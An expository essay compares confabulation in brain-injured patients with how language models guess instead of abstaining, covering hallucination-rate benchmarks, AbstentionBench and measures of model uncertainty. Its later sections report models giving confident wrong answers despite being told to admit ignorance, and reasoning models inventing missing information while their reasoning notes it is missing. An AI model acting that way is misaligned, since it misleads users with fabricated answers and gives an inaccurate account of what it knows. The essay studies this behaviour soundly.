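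The same review also includes contrary evidence from a 1996 study, in which Correa and colleagues asked 20 people with Alzheimer's disease, 18 with milder memory problems and 18 healthy people to estimate how many words they had just recalled. The Alzheimer's patients overestimated, but across the groups the size of the error was unrelated to the number of intrusions, or falsely recalled words. If poor self-monitoring caused false memories, we would expect some relation. However, estimating a total score is a different task from rating individual answers, and intrusions are a poor measure of confabulation, since Nahum and colleagues found them unrelated to its other forms.

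Another problem is that researchers measure the feeling of knowing with trivia or with sentences and word pairs learned in the laboratory, whereas confabulators make most of their errors about their own lives. A more direct experiment would compare confabulating and non-confabulating patients with similar lesions and recognition scores. Both the questions and the recognition test would be about events in the patients' lives that relatives could confirm.

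### What a faulty feeling of knowing would do

If a patient's feeling of knowing were too weak, he would stop searching his memory early and say "I don't know" about things he could have remembered. If it were too strong, he would keep searching for answers he never had, and would be more likely to come up with a wrong one. If it were simply inaccurate, he might say "I don't know" as often as anyone else, but in response to questions he could have answered.

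That last pattern does occur in Alzheimer's disease. In a 2002 study in the review by Brandt and colleagues, 16 patients predicted that they would recognise a missing word about as often as 16 healthy older people did, but the patients were wrong more often when they said yes.

Moscovitch reports that confabulating patients' most common error is to give no answer, or a very thin one, even when a better search would have produced the answer. Most of them recall very little unaided but score in the normal range on recognition tests. This looks like a feeling of knowing that is too weak, though Moscovitch attributes it to a failure to start and organise a search. A patient could be certain that he would recognise his old school and still have no idea how to remember its name. Having patients rate their feeling of knowing before the recognition test would distinguish the two explanations.

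Giving up may protect a patient from confabulating. Moscovitch asked four confabulators to describe an event from their lives in response to words such as "letter" or "angry", and a historical event in response to words such as "battle". One of them could produce nothing, and she confabulated least in daily life. The other three needed more prompting than healthy people and confabulated about half of what they produced.

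The feeling of knowing may also be too strong in some patients. Moscovitch informally tested one patient on places in Toronto. The man located the familiar landmarks and said he didn't know where the unfamiliar ones were, but he confabulated about places he half recognised. On Koriat's account, a half-familiar name could bring up enough loosely related material to make someone feel they know the answer, while Princess Lolita's name would bring up almost nothing. One informal test can't establish this, but it suggests that researchers should look for misplaced answers to questions about half-familiar things, where the feeling of knowing matters most.

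Even a very inaccurate feeling of knowing would not explain the main symptom. The man who describes yesterday's work at the office isn't aware that he has failed to remember. Experimenters usually ask for a feeling-of-knowing judgment after recall has failed, though *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session* (2022) notes that they don't always do so. They could ask him whether he would recognise what he really did yesterday, but he believes he has just told them. A strong feeling of knowing might have started him searching his memory, but it doesn't require him to accept what he finds, just as a person who feels sure of knowing Australia's capital can still reject Sydney when it comes to mind.

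Healthy older people sometimes have almost no useful feeling of knowing, yet they do not seem to confabulate. In *Relations between Feeling-of-knowing and Frontal lobe functionning in older adults*, older participants predicted their recognition of newly learned material no better than chance, and their accuracy was closely related to their scores on tests of frontal function. Twelve healthy controls in a 1992 Alzheimer's study couldn't predict their recognition of newly learned sentences either. Other experiments, however, have found older adults as accurate as young ones.

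Schnyer's patients are harder to reconcile with any explanation based on the feeling of knowing. They had damage in the region that researchers most often link to confabulation, and their feeling of knowing was poor. Yet they could still tell which of their answers were right, an ability that confabulating patients appear to have lost. Either confabulators have additional damage, or rating one's choice on a recognition test is a different skill from sensing that something is wrong with a memory of yesterday as it comes to mind.

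## Do confabulating patients sense that an answer is wrong, and do they act on it?

A healthy person asked what they did yesterday may first think of being at the office, then remember that yesterday was a Sunday. They drop the memory and try again without mentioning it. Confabulating patients say such memories aloud and sometimes act on them. They may not sense that anything is wrong with the memory, or they may sense it and carry on anyway.

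### The strategic retrieval account

Moscovitch argued in 1995 that confabulation comes from damage to strategic retrieval, the deliberate, effortful part of remembering. He developed the idea with Asaf Gilboa and other colleagues in a 2006 paper that includes the feeling of rightness as a step in strategic retrieval.

Remembering begins with a cue, usually a question. A specific cue can bring up a memory by itself, as the name of an old school may bring up a memory of its front gate. With a vague cue, such as "What did you do last weekend?", the person has to search. They work out what the question requires and use what they know about their own life and the world to narrow it down, until they find a cue specific enough to bring up a memory.

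The memory then has to pass two checks. The first is the feeling of rightness, which comes almost at once and without effort. In the second, which is slower and conscious, the person considers whether the memory answers the question and agrees with everything else they know. If the memory fails, they search again until something passes or they give up. The person who remembered that yesterday was a Sunday caught the error at the second check.

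According to Moscovitch, patients leave a question unanswered when the cue brings up nothing and they fail to start a proper search. They confabulate when a faulty memory comes up and they say it without evaluating it properly. Damage to memory itself produces more faulty memories for them to catch, but patients whose memory loss isn't severe can confabulate too.

Research on frontal damage in general supports the part about searching, because it shows that such damage can spare memories while making them harder to find. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews a study that sampled sixteen events over an extended period and later tested people's memory of them. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and used no strategy of their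 own to put them in order, but they described the events they did recall in as much detail as healthy people did. Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, recalled fewer events and in much less detail.

The part of the explanation about checking is harder to test and can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a patient's checking failed is that he said something false, then failed checking doesn't explain why he said it. Researchers need a task that measures checking on its own.

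### Equally sure when right and when wrong

Gilboa and colleagues came close to testing this in the third experiment of their 2006 paper. They compared four confabulating patients with healthy people and with eight patients who had had the same kind of aneurysm but did not confabulate. The eight patients are the important comparison because the aneurysm alone can't explain a difference between them and the confabulators.

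Only the confabulators accepted implausible events as part of their own past. They also made mistakes about the details of familiar stories, where they were equally high in confidence whether they were right or wrong. The flat respondent in the example of the hundred questions likewise had the same confidence in every answer.

The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. "Equally high" means that the researchers did not find a difference, and with four patients they could easily have missed one. The confidence scale also had only two points. Suppose a patient is 95% sure of each right answer and 75% sure of each wrong one. His confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but if both levels fall in the upper half of the scale, he gives every answer the same rating and appears unable to tell them apart.

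Even a crude scale can detect strong doubt, however. The heedless respondent in the same example gave wrong answers despite having a confidence of only 0.3 in them. A patient like that would have chosen the lower rating for his errors if he reported his confidence honestly. Gilboa's confabulators may have had a faint signal that the scale missed, but there is no sign that they had strong doubts.

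*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) describes a cleaner test of checking, based on the semantic illusion. Many people accept the statement that Moses brought two animals of each kind onto the Ark, although they know it was Noah. Judging such a statement true or false takes little memory search, because the statement supplies the material. If confabulators still do badly, poor search is unlikely to be the reason.

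The experimenters varied how close in meaning the wrong word was to the right one, from related words such as Moses to unrelated words. In every group, closeness affected how strong the illusion was. Patients with and without confabulation both found related words harder to reject than healthy people did, but only the confabulators also accepted unrelated words more often.

That difference fits the idea of two checks fairly well. To reject Moses, a person has to stop and compare him with Noah, and several kinds of brain damage might make that harder. An unrelated name should seem wrong immediately. If only confabulators accept it, they may lack the quick feeling that something is wrong, while sharing a weakness in slow checking with other patients. The study's explanation also involves two checking processes, but it didn't measure the feeling of rightness directly.

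The result could also reflect a liberal response bias, which is a tendency to say "yes" or "true" readily whatever the evidence. A confabulator with this bias might notice that an unrelated name is odd and still accept the statement. Counts of accepted statements can't distinguish between these explanations. We would need to know how sure the patients were, or whether a penalty for accepting false statements made them choose more carefully.

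### Schnider's reality filter

Schnider, who studied the man planning a deer hunt and the lawyer looking for her files, proposes a different explanation. He thinks that a mechanism he calls orbitofrontal reality filtering separates thoughts that concern the present from those that don't, and that patients who act on their confabulations have lost it. Healthy people often think of old plans and past jobs without acting on them. The lawyer's memories of files and courts were presumably real, but she mistakenly treated them as relevant to her present situation.

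Nahum and colleagues, of Schnider's group, place this filter in a part of the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex and in deeper structures connected with it. In recordings from healthy people, the filter's electrical signal appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory is evoked. A patient without the filter could not notice the error at that stage, and any later conscious thought would start from a memory that already seemed current.

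The group tests the filter in two ways. In the first, a person points out the pictures that recur in a long series, as in the 1996 study, and then does the same with a second series made from the same pictures, counting only repetitions within that series. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity is no help. The person has to sense whether a picture belongs to what is happening now. The score, called temporal context confusion, is

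TCC = *F*₂/*H*₂ − *F*₁/*H*₁,

where *H* is the number of repetitions the person correctly points out, *F* is the number of pictures they wrongly call repeated, and the subscripts stand for the two series.

Suppose a patient finds 40 repetitions in each series and makes 4 false claims in the first and 20 in the second. His score is 20/40 − 4/40 = 0.4, above the cutoff of 0.28 that Schnider's group reported for healthy people. If each series contains 40 repetitions and 80 first appearances, a patient who says "yes" to everything has a ratio of 80/40 = 2 both times and scores 0. So a general readiness to say "yes" doesn't produce the confusion that this test measures.

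The second test concerns extinction, which here means learning that an expected outcome no longer happens. A person first learns which choice leads to the outcome, then has to abandon that choice when the outcome stops. Nahum and colleagues found that patients who acted on their confabulations made errors 74% of the time after the expected outcome failed to occur, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. Guessing between two options would be wrong about half the time, so the first group seems to have persisted with the old choice.

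This looks much like patients' behaviour on the ward. A patient who is sure his colleagues are waiting for him goes back to the door even though he never meets them. However, the test doesn't show why patients persist. They may not register that the expected outcome didn't occur, or they may register it and still make the same choice.

Nahum and colleagues attribute only some confabulations to a failure of reality filtering. Performance on the two filter tests was strongly linked to acting on false beliefs and to disorientation. Momentary confabulations, the false answers given in conversation, were associated with only one of the tests. The man who told of soldiers landing in his garden failed both, but his cognitive problems were so widespread that his failure provides little evidence about the filter in particular.

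### Where the accounts agree and differ

In both accounts, confabulation starts when a memory comes to mind that shouldn't and a quick check fails to stop it. Both treat the patient as sincere and implicate the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes. Nahum and colleagues describe the reality filter as compatible with the main ideas of the monitoring theories, among which they include Moscovitch's.

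The accounts disagree about what the quick check detects. A feeling of rightness concerns whether a memory is correct, whereas the reality filter concerns whether a thought applies now. A lawyer's memory of preparing for court, for example, can be accurate but irrelevant today. If confabulators accept an unrelated name in the sentence about who built the Ark, or are equally sure of true and false details in a fairy tale, confusion about the present can hardly be the reason, because the correct answers don't depend on today's date. These results favour the broader account of Moscovitch and Gilboa.

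Schnider's side has good grounds to reply that the broader account groups together patients who should be kept apart. In *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality* (2003), Schnider criticises theories that explain provoked and spontaneous confabulations within one framework. His group compared patients whose amnesia was about equally severe and found that executive functions, the abilities involved in planning and controlling one's own thinking, did not distinguish those who acted on confabulations from those who didn't. Any theory that attributes such behaviour to a general weakness in deliberate, effortful thought has to explain this finding. It is easier to reconcile with a specific failure of the quick feeling of rightness than with a failure of slow checking.

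In *Confabulation: What is associated with its rise and fall?* (2017), Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, found some support for each. They tested 24 confabulating patients, 11 amnesic patients with brain injuries who did not confabulate, and 6 healthy people, then followed the confabulators for nine months. The confabulators had higher scores for temporal context confusion than the healthy people, and their scores fell during the same months as their confabulations, but the two measures did not correlate closely. The severity of memory loss, especially for the patient's own past, and errors on executive tests best predicted how much a patient confabulated and how that changed.

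The executive test that stood out asks for estimates that few people have learned, such as how fast a horse can gallop. To do well, a person has to come up with a figure and reject it if it is absurd, which is close to the slow check in the strategic retrieval account. The conflict with Schnider's results may be smaller than it looks, because Bajo and colleagues counted false answers in an interview, while Schnider's group sorted patients by whether they acted on false beliefs. Slow checking may affect how many false things a patient says without determining whether he acts on them, for example by trying to leave for work.

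### Do any patients have doubts?

Henry, who said he had been married for four months and had adopted his four children, is the patient HW in Moscovitch's chapter. His interview shows that he still checked at least some of his answers. When the examiner asked his age, which was 61, he first said 40. Without being prompted to reconsider, he changed his answer to 42, then excused himself and said 62.

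HW also saw that something was odd about his marriage. He laughed at having four children after four months, and agreed when the examiner asked whether it sounded a little strange. The examiner then told him that according to his record he had been married for over 30 years, and asked whether that sounded more reasonable. HW said no, and when asked whether he really believed in the four months, he said yes. Later he said he had been married before, to explain why he had married so late. When the examiner pointed out that divorce would be difficult for a Catholic, he said the first marriage had been invalid.

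Moscovitch calls HW's answer of four months a primary confabulation, and the adoptions and the earlier marriage secondary ones. HW gave the first as an honest answer to a simple question and produced the others to reconcile it with things he knew to be true. So HW could detect a contradiction, at least with help, but he responded by revising his story while keeping the false belief. Under the strategic retrieval account, a memory that feels right might well persist this way, because the person looks for the mistake everywhere else.

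The interview doesn't support the view that HW doubted his answer and gave it anyway. His sense of strangeness came after he had answered, in reply to a leading question. People can also find something strange and still be sure that it happened. When asked directly, HW did not say that he was unsure.

A patient in the paper by Gilboa and colleagues had a clearer conflict. He reported vivid memories that he knew were untrue. The memories still seemed real to him, but he had rejected them, presumably by reasoning about what could have happened. His case is good evidence that the quick check and the slow one can disagree. But he is almost the opposite of the heedless respondent, because he acted on what he knew and told the researchers that the memories were false.

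Clear cases of patients who knew an answer was wrong and confabulated anyway may be rare partly because of how confabulation is defined. If a patient says something he knows is false, a doctor will probably call it a lie. A patient with only a slight doubt would still count as confabulating, and a doctor could easily miss the doubt unless he asked about it. M.L., who felt compelled to answer every question, might have been such a patient, but no one knows whether she doubted her answers.

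Patients' reactions to correction don't establish whether they sense that an answer is wrong. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a 2017 clinical trial, describes them as having a great feeling of rightness and strongly resisting the truth. Moscovitch reports more varied reactions. Some of his patients clung to their stories, others dropped them at once in deference to the examiner, and most seemed not to care much either way. A patient who gives up a story readily may never have been sure of it, or may just be agreeable.

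In Moscovitch's experience, patients were no longer indifferent once a confabulation led them to act, and those who had a plan to carry out were hard to stop. People don't usually try repeatedly to leave a hospital because of something they only half believe, so these patients seem more likely to have been strongly confident but mistaken than to have ignored a doubt.

### Monitoring and control measured separately

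In *Memory, decision-making, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmpfc)*, Hebscher, Barkan-Abramski and colleagues (2016) measured how well the confidence of patients with prefrontal damage matched the accuracy of their answers, and how closely their decisions to answer followed their confidence. Case histories can't show either of these. Morris Goldsmith, one of the researchers, had developed the method with Koriat for the experiments on students in Haifa.

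As in those experiments, the patients first answered every general-knowledge question and rated their confidence, which tests monitoring. They could then withhold answers to improve their result, which tests control.

Hebscher and colleagues expected a curved relationship between the ratings and the decisions. Research on decision-making suggests that people can easily decide to give an answer they are 95% sure of, or to withhold one they are 5% sure of, but find the decision difficult at 50%. Their confidence in the decision is therefore high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle. Hebscher and colleagues found such a relationship, and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex weakened it.

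They then compared the patients' results with the locations of their lesions. Damage to the subcallosal part of the ventromedial region, beneath the front of the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, was associated with poor monitoring. Patients whose damage also included the posterior orbitofrontal cortex, where Schnider locates the reality filter, had poor control as well.

The most informative comparison was between patients who were still confabulating, patients who had stopped, and patients who had never confabulated. Current confabulators were worse at both monitoring and control than patients who had never confabulated. Former confabulators were worse at monitoring, but their control was intact.

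The former confabulators still had a faulty sense of whether their answers were right, so this fault alone is not enough to keep a patient confabulating. If they had recovered by regaining control over which answers they gave, they would now withhold more answers, including some correct ones, and make fewer errors.

Hebscher and colleagues did not follow the same patients from illness to recovery, so the former confabulators may have had intact control all along, because their damage had spared the posterior orbitofrontal cortex, and may have recovered for some other reason. Bajo and colleagues, who did follow patients over time, found that confabulation declined as memory and executive performance improved. Better memory alone would give a patient fewer false memories to reject.

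The use of general knowledge is also a limitation, since a patient who has adequate control over what he says about geography might have none over what he says about yesterday. Lesion maps are never exact in these patients either. McCormick and colleagues point out that a ruptured aneurysm tends to damage the connections between brain regions as well as the regions, and that the metal clip surgeons use to stop the bleeding can make an MRI scan impossible.

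### A faulty signal or a lax threshold?

"Impaired control" could mean that a patient's confidence threshold for answering is too low, or that confidence has little effect on whether he answers. The weaker relationship between confidence ratings and decisions to answer after ventromedial damage points to the second problem, because a patient whose threshold was merely low would still withhold the answers he trusted least.

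Cheerful, over-optimistic patients might have a lax threshold, answering on weak evidence because they don't mind being wrong. Bajo and colleagues found that confabulating patients were more elated and less aware of their own difficulties than non-confabulating patients. But neither elation nor lack of awareness correlated with how severely patients confabulated or how much they improved, so elation may accompany confabulation without doing much to cause it. Lack of awareness is also ambiguous between a lax threshold and failed monitoring, since a patient whose monitoring had failed would be unaware of his mistakes too.

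Raising the penalty for wrong answers, as in the Haifa experiments, would be a more direct test, but there is little evidence of this kind. The experiment by Hebscher and colleagues comes closest. Patients could improve their result by withholding weak answers, and the current confabulators did this poorly. Nobody raised the penalty to see whether they would do better.

Treatment could help in the same way, and clinicians have a practical reason to try it. Francis, MacCallum and Pierce (2022) note in *Interventions for confabulation* that confabulation can obstruct rehabilitation. But fewer confabulations after treatment would not by themselves show what had changed. Trials would also have to count right answers, because a patient who had only learned to keep quiet would give fewer of those too.

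On present evidence, a faulty signal explains confabulation considerably better than a lax threshold. Confabulators were as confident of wrong story details as of right ones, they accepted statements that should have seemed wrong at once, and those who act on their beliefs behave like people who are sure. Both current and former confabulators also showed poor monitoring. Each of these findings comes from a small group or can be interpreted another way. However, no study has yet found a patient who rates his false memories as doubtful but still reports them as fact, as the lax-threshold explanation requires.

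The results of Hebscher and colleagues count against the simplest version of this view, in which only the signal is faulty. Patients who still confabulate also seem to make poor use of whatever signal they have left. If this is true for memories of their own lives as well as for general knowledge, patients could recover without regaining a reliable sense of which memories are true, provided they learned to distrust the ones that matter.

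## How often do language models guess instead of abstaining?

Some experiments on confabulation had only four confabulating patients. Language models are much easier to study, because a testing firm can ask dozens of them the same thousands of questions under the same instructions. These tests measure how often models guess but provide little evidence about why.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

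The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the firm's test of factual knowledge, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The answer is Faulkner County. "Polk County, Arkansas" would be a typical hallucination, since it is the right kind of place in the right state.

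The models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. They are told to make it clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model says it doesn't know but mentions two possible answers, the reply still counts as not attempted.

The firm defines the hallucination rate as

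incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions, so correct answers don't count toward it. Suppose that model A gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 16. It guessed on 24 of the 40 questions it failed to answer correctly, so its rate is 60%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
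|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 36 |
| B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 20% | 16 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% | −20 |

Model A can answer twice as many questions as model B, but is three times as likely to guess when it can't answer. Model C guesses at a lower rate than A but gives many more wrong answers, because there are far more questions it can't answer. Model A guessed on 60% of the questions it couldn't answer, while 29% of all the answers it gave were wrong (24 of 84).

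Real models show the same pattern. When the test came out in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Among models whose size was public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones answered more questions correctly but didn't consistently guess less.

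A model could get a perfect rate of 0% by never answering, so the firm also publishes a net score, shown in the last column of the table. This is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Even this score favors abstaining, since a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, although some are probably mistakes that the model learned, just as many people have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Others are marked wrong only because the grading is strict. For example, the grader rejects "1.5" as a program's version number if the right answer is "1.5.0". The true rate of guessing must therefore be somewhat lower than the published rate. But all models get the same questions and the same grader, so these errors are unlikely to explain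 very large differences between models.

Figures from other sources may not be comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51% that month, so the two organizations can't have measured the same thing.

### From 4% to 59%

In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1 of the test. It dropped questions that were already public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). All the rates below are from this version. Those for the first four models come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and those for the last two from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others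 at their maximum.

| Model | Maker | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so ignorance doesn't explain its high rate of guessing. Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model, also guessed often. Before Fable 5.2 came out, it had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was only 46. It must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly two-thirds of those it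 didn't get right.

Whether reluctance to guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. The published rate and net score for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives Carbon 54 and Opus 48. Jackson and colleagues mention that a later version of the score could halve the penalty. The two models would then score about the same, and a guess would raise the expected score when confidence was above one third, instead of one half.

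The spread in the table is strong evidence that a high rate of guessing is not built into the technology. All of these large language models received the same instructions, yet some guessed more than ten times as readily as others. Rates have also changed quickly between models from the same company. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a fall of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. A rate that changes this much from one model to the next probably depends on choices developers make in training, which can reward guessing.

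Carbon's results show that the Gemini models are selective about which questions they skip, rather than just answering less often. About 93% of the answers Carbon gave were correct. If it had skipped questions at random, it could have answered about 93% of all the questions correctly, far more than any other model on the leaderboard, where the highest accuracy was 68%. So it must have abstained mainly on questions that it would have got wrong.

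The test can't show how often a model abstains when it would have answered correctly. Argon got 48% of the questions right, ten percentage points less than Carbon. It may be able to answer fewer questions correctly, or it may have a higher confidence threshold and abstain on some it would have gotten right. To find out, the testers would have to make both models answer every question, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with their students.

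### Questions that have no answer

Every question in the Artificial Analysis test has an answer that somebody knows, but doctors have asked confabulating patients about people who don't exist and facts that nobody remembers. The most similar large test for language models is *AbstentionBench*, which contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer, from 20 datasets. In one question, a dog's owner says that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. The model should answer that the dose depends on the dog's weight.

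Some of the questions have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern events after the model's training, or leave out essential information. The researchers created mathematics and science questions of this last kind by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. They then measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have. Another language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

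The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. They abstained almost perfectly on the Known Unknowns question set, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions that lack information needed for an answer. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason made them less likely to abstain. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. The researchers compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions solved more problems but abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information and carried on. When the researchers let one of them reason for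 longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse, depending on the set of questions.

The intermediate steps contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did. The steps might mention the missing information and still lead to a definite number. This resembles HW, who agreed that his story sounded strange but kept to it. But a written chain of reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so mentioning the missing information doesn't prove that the model had a usable signal.

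The researchers also tested one family of models at successive stages of training. The early stages, in which a model learns from examples of good replies and from people's preferences, generally increased abstention, except on questions with missing information. The last stage, which rewards correct solutions to checkable problems, reduced abstention. That result fits the comparison of finished models, but it doesn't show that reasoning and caution are incompatible. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at a high reasoning setting, although on a different kind of question.

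### Do models fail on the same questions as patients?

Most confabulating patients say "I don't know" to plainly unanswerable questions, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did, but give wrong answers to questions that seem ordinary, such as what they did yesterday. Similarly, the older language models in AbstentionBench did best on questions to which nobody knows the answer and did badly when a question looked like thousands of others but lacked one necessary fact.

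The resemblance is weaker for things that don't exist. A question about Princess Lolita falsely assumes that she exists, and false premises were among the persistent difficulties for these models. Healthy people and most of the amnesic patients had little trouble with questions about her. But a false premise need not involve an invented name, as when someone asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. Everything in that question is familiar except the word "second", which makes it more like the statement that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, which many healthy people accept. A model that gives a year for the second prize may be making an ordinary human mistake, whereas one that gives a biography of Princess Lolita would be doing what only a minority of patients do.

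A model can easily reject an invented name if it says "I don't know" whenever a name is unfamiliar. Half-familiar names are a harder test, as they were for the patient who confabulated about places in Toronto that he only partly recognised. To compare models with patients properly, an experimenter would ask the same model matched questions about invented people, obscure real people and famous people. If the model's errors were concentrated on the obscure names, its weakness would be much like that patient's. If it wrote equally confident biographies for all three groups, it would be closer to M.L., who answered impossible questions as readily as easy ones.

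The *Loveless v. Diehl* question is half-familiar. A model trained on a lot of American law will have seen many Arkansas cases and counties, so it can always name a plausible county. Nearly all the questions in the Artificial Analysis test are like this, so a model that guesses at a high rate on it might still decline to answer a question about Princess Lolita.

### Permission to abstain

Artificial Analysis tells every model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, yet the latest OpenAI models still guess on more than half of the questions they don't answer correctly. Telling models this is therefore not enough to stop them from guessing. Most of the patients who were asked about Princess Lolita said "I don't know", although the examiner never told them that this answer was acceptable. The two sets of questions are too different to show that models are worse at abstaining than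 patients.

More detailed instructions can help. AbstentionBench tested a prompt that described when a model should not give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without a marked increase in needless abstentions. The researchers doubted that it had improved the models' ability to reason about uncertainty. Their doubt is reasonable, since the prompt had told the models what to look for.

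A prompt's wording can also make a model abstain for the wrong reason, as the extra option did in the experiments by Ling and colleagues. A prompt that lowers the hallucination rate may therefore have made the model better at abstaining when it would be wrong, or only more likely to abstain on any question.

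## Do language models carry a signal that they do not know?

When a language model makes up a birthday, its internal activity may indicate that it doesn't know the answer, even if its reply doesn't. Researchers can look for such a signal because some developers publish the whole model, including the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone can then record the activity inside the model while it reads a question, or change that activity and see what happens to the answer. A doctor can ask a patient how sure he is, but can't check whether the patient's brain registered a doubt that he didn't mention.

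### Before the answer and after it

A language model could have a useful signal of whether it knows the answer as soon as it has read a question, and another of whether its answer is right, but only once it has one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied both signals in models built by Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They called the first P(IK), the probability that "I know", and the second P(True).

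P(IK) resembles the feeling of knowing because neither concerns a particular answer. But in studies of the feeling of knowing, people have usually just failed to recall an answer and judge whether they would recognise it. P(IK) is a prediction, made before any attempt to answer, that the model will produce the right answer.

P(True) resembles the feeling of rightness in that both concern an answer that already exists. But the feeling of rightness comes quickly and spontaneously, whereas Kadavath and colleagues obtained P(True) by showing a model its own answer and asking whether it was true. This procedure is closer to the slow, deliberate check in Moscovitch's account of remembering. P(True) is also less of a self-assessment than it sounds, because in this set-up the model couldn't tell text it had written from text someone had given it.

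### Four ways to measure doubt

The measure that takes the least computation is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If a model gives "Polk" a probability of 0.4 and then gives "County" 0.9, the answer "Polk County" has a probability of 0.36.

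A low probability can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the facts. A model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Paris, France", which are all the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem with multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. In this format, the probabilities from their largest models were well calibrated. Both calibration and accuracy fell when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above", which a model should choose only if every other option is wrong.

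Another approach is to ask the same question several times. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an uncertain model tends to give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three birthdays in three attempts. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A simple version has three steps:

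1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A second language model can do this by judging whether two answers imply each other.
3. Find the share *p*ᵢ of the answers that falls in each group *i*, and compute

SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same and 1 if they divide evenly between two meanings. Here are three invented examples:

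| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" (6), "It's Paris" (3), "Paris, France" (1) | 0 |
| County of the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl* | Polk (5), Faulkner (3), Pulaski (2) | 1.49 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney (10) | 0 |

Differences in wording no longer affect the score, because all ten answers about France form one group. But a model that makes the same mistake every time, as in the last row, gets the same score as one that answers correctly every time.

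Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked six models for a confidence score from 0 to 100% on trivia questions. The AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.64. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Poor self-reports don't prove that a model, or a person, lacks a signal of not knowing.

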